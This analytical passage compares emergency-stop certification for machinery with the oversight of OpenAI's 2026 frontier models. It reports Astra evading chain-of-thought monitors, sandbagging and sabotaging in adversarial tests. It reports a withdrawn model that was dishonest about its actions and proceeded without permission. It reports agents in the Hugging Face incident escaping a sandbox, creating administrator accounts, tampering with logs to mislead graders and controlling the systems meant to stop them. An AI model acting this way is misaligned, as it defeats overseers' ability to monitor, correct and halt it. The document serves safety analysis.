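Real use can also reveal faults that nobody had tested for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the evaluations before its release to staff had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company then added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, and tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned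 actions, and that it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Such a replay is a good check that known faults will not recur unnoticed, but it is much weaker evidence about faults nobody has seen yet, the kind that led to the pause.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and raise an alarm if the text mentions, for instance, getting around a restriction. Nobody uses the stop without this alarm, just as nobody stops a conveyor until an operator notices the trapped sleeve.

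In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, and acknowledged that this kind of monitoring had become less dependable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately perform badly without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without triggering the company's internal monitors.

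OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, so they show what Astra is capable of rather than how it tends to behave. The company also considers Astra better aligned, meaning it more reliably acts as its developers intend. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitoring flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

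That last figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the number of flags depends on both the behaviour and the monitor:

flags = serious misaligned actions × share that the monitor catches

If the monitor had caught 90% of Sol's misaligned actions but only 45% of Astra's, the flags would have halved without any change in behaviour. This is an extreme assumption, since monitors also have access to what a model does and OpenAI's other evaluations also suggest an improvement. But a developer claiming better conduct has to measure the monitor's catch rate for each new model.

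The next version shows that alignment does not improve with every release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, cites newspaper interviews reporting that OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The tests showed that the model was not always honest about what it had done and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring at this scale takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI accepted this overhead after an incident in which its agents were not monitored this way.

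### The Hugging Face incident as a record of stopping times

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing whether they could exploit security flaws and had switched off certain safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access, but got out through a server that supplied them with software packages.

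OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Its dates are the most detailed public record so far of how long it took to notice and stop AI agents that were doing harm.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the evaluation, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| **5 July** | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the compromised package server offline |
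| **7 July** | Cyber evaluations resume with new restrictions |
| **8 July** | Agents reach the internet through another flaw in the same software |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| **19 July** | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| **20 July** | OpenAI stops the evaluation and links the agents to the attack |
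| **23 July** | Staff report that they have shut down all workloads using the research model's family |
| **25 July** | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| **29 July** | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more saved version from the family |

The agents reached the internet on 8 July, eleven days before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI then needed about a day to stop the evaluation and another nine days to find the last running version. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. The stop path worked reasonably well once somebody used it, but by then the break-in had been over for a week.

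The alert of 27 June could have led to a stop two weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A safety relay prevents the next start until somebody has replaced the welded contact. Before the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had closed the flaw it knew about, but the agents kept their new habit of looking for a way out and found another one within a day.

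OpenAI learned of its own role in the attack almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found out that Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The incident provides less evidence about how agents behave towards the stop itself. OpenAI found that the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks, some of which were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents sometimes tried to tamper with logs to mislead the automatic graders, but OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Nothing in its account suggests that they were trying to avoid being switched off.

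They did make the stop harder, though. On 19 July agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials. Deleting an account achieves little if the means of creating another remains available. The agents also gained administrator rights over part of the system that starts and stops workloads. A stop command sent through that system is not independent of agents that can control it.

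The record of stopping times comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page outside analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore leaves out the decision of 27 June and the containment after 19 July, which an assessor of the stop would have examined first.

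OpenAI has since set a target for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The total of one hour would be a huge improvement on eleven days. The company claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible for the July agents, whose reasoning was often explicit, but the same monitoring may catch less in models like Astra.

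### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The 2024 paper *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommended borrowing the practice from aviation and nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on those industries again to rethink what a safety case for advanced AI should contain.

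On 28 September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". The company doubts it can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

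卜 lists the requirements in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation must cover the training itself, the sandbox and live monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause all the affected runs.

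The best of these measures automatically pauses the training run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. Like a stop circuit that acts on loss of current, it is triggered by the absence of a signal, so the run pauses even if the engineer is asleep or the pager is broken. It would not have helped on 27 June, when people responded and decided to carry on, and it doesn't help if the monitor never raises an alert.

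The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from research to public release. It also stated that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxes without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of them. The company thereby admits that evidence about a model's behavior is not enough on its own to show that the model is safe, and these precautions are a reasonable response.

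The dissenting colleague and the senior reviewers all work for OpenAI. By the standards of IEC 61508, that is the kind of independence acceptable at the lower safety integrity levels. Outside assessors arrived in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms for Apollo, which is to put six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims:

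- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is the closest anyone has come to a specification for conduct, but the claims aren't independent. If monitors could not detect the reasoning behind subversion, a finding that models had not attempted it would be much less reliable. An assessor should therefore begin with detectability, which had just worsened in Astra.

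OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was more restricted, because it was subject to a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the text. The blogger thezvi approves of the four organisations but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

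### The machinery bar applied to AI

The table compares what a safety PLC needs for the conveyor's emergency stop with the evidence for OpenAI's most advanced models at the end of 2026. OpenAI has published unusually detailed accounts of its failures, so a developer that discloses less would not necessarily do better.

| Requirement | Safety PLC on the conveyor | OpenAI's most advanced models | Result |
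|---|---|---|---|
| **Defined safe state** | The motor has no power | Ending the processes halts a model, but OpenAI also had to remove accounts and keys that agents left behind | Partly met |
| **Known failure modes** | Lists of faults for each kind of part | OpenAI saw failures in internal use that its evaluations had not captured | Unmet |
| **Independent stop path** | Contactors that open without the main program | Agents gained control of systems that run workloads; OpenAI has since added separate barriers | Partly met |
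| **Frozen version** | The certificate names a version | METR tested a final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model in training keeps changing | Partly met |
| **Representative tests** | Somebody presses the button in every mode | The Indian Express reports that developers still have to track whether models recognise tests | Unmet |
| **Outside assessor** | A test body examines hardware and system software | Four organisations have access, which thezvi considers too limited | Partly met |
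| **Field record** | Years of service in many plants | One detailed incident, in which OpenAI took eleven days to notice that agents had reached the internet | Unmet |

A developer could dispute some of these results, since OpenAI, for instance, has stopped its own models many times. In August it was keeping a significant number of workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements, and in September it paused training again after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. But most of these pauses were planned, so the company chose the moment and had time to prepare. They are evidence that the stop path works when there is no emergency. A field record for an emergency stop would have to show how often staff tried to stop a model in a hurry, how long it took and what they missed.

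Engineers know how to fix the gaps in the safe state and the stop path, but nobody yet has a way to list the failure modes of a large language model or to be sure that it cannot distinguish a test from real work.

### What a certificate could cover now

An assessor could certify a small, separate stop path under existing standards. Suppose a company trains its models in fifty server rooms. Each room's power passes through two monitored contactors, and a button in a locked control room opens them. A similar device disconnects the network cables. Nothing in the circuit takes commands from the computers it shuts off. The calculation for the conveyor's two-channel stop applies almost unchanged. If the company trips each room once a month, it will have 300 tests in six months, enough to claim SIL 2 by measurement alone, provided that every test succeeds and the rooms were running realistic work.

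The strongest argument for such a certificate is that it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Machine designers never had to prove that the PLC program running a drilling machine was free of errors, because they put the emergency stop in a separate circuit. A contactor likewise opens whether the model is well-behaved, deceptive or making mistakes. Legislators could require the certificate today, and a company that objected would have to explain why its servers should meet a weaker stop requirement than a conveyor.

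The assessor would still find problems that don't occur on a conveyor. Server rooms have backup batteries and generators, so the contactors have to be between the batteries and the computers. The software that manages large computing clusters often restarts a job on other machines when the first ones fail, so cutting power to one room may cause it to restart the model in another. The stop therefore has to block a restart everywhere until a person resets it, as ISO 13850 requires for machines. Other people's work may be running in the same room, so the company needs a list of what must not lose power.

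The opposing argument is that the certificate would cover the part that contributed least to what went wrong in July. The Hugging Face agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so cutting the power on 8 July would have stopped them. Nobody cut it because nobody with the authority knew there was a reason to. Credentials the agents had found remained valid until their owners changed them, and files the agents had stored with other companies stayed there. If somebody had copied the model to another company's computers, a button in OpenAI's control room would have had no effect on that copy.

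The chance that a stop prevents harm is roughly a product of three factors:

P(success) = P(noticed in time) × P(every copy and account found) × P(stop path works)

Suppose the company notices half of all dangerous incidents in time and finds every copy and account in 80% of those. With a stop path that fails once in ten uses, the stop prevents harm in 36% of incidents. With one that fails only once in 1,000, the figure rises to 40%, so a company could advertise a SIL 3 stop and still fail to prevent most of the harm. If it kept the poor stop path but noticed 90% of incidents in time, it would prevent harm in 65%. The inputs are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, and the mining study reached a similar one about operators who fail to press the button.

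This is a good reason to limit what the certificate claims, but not to do without one. Detection and a complete list of copies are useless if the stop then fails, and the stop path is the only one of the three factors that an assessor can already quantify reliably. The risk is that lawmakers will accept a certified button as proof that a system can "come to a halt in a safe state", which would leave developers little reason to improve the other two factors.

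A better specification would cover them as well. For the server rooms it might read: "Within one hour of a priority alert, every process that runs the model ends, in every location, and every credential it could use stops working. Nothing restarts until a named person allows it." The company can measure much of this with drills. An outside assessor hides a harmless copy of a model in the company's systems, raises an alert without warning, and records how long the staff take to shut down everything, including the copy. OpenAI needed ten days from the alert of 19 July. If a company passed 29 such drills in a row, it could claim with 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than one case in ten, at least where the copies are no better hidden than the assessor's.
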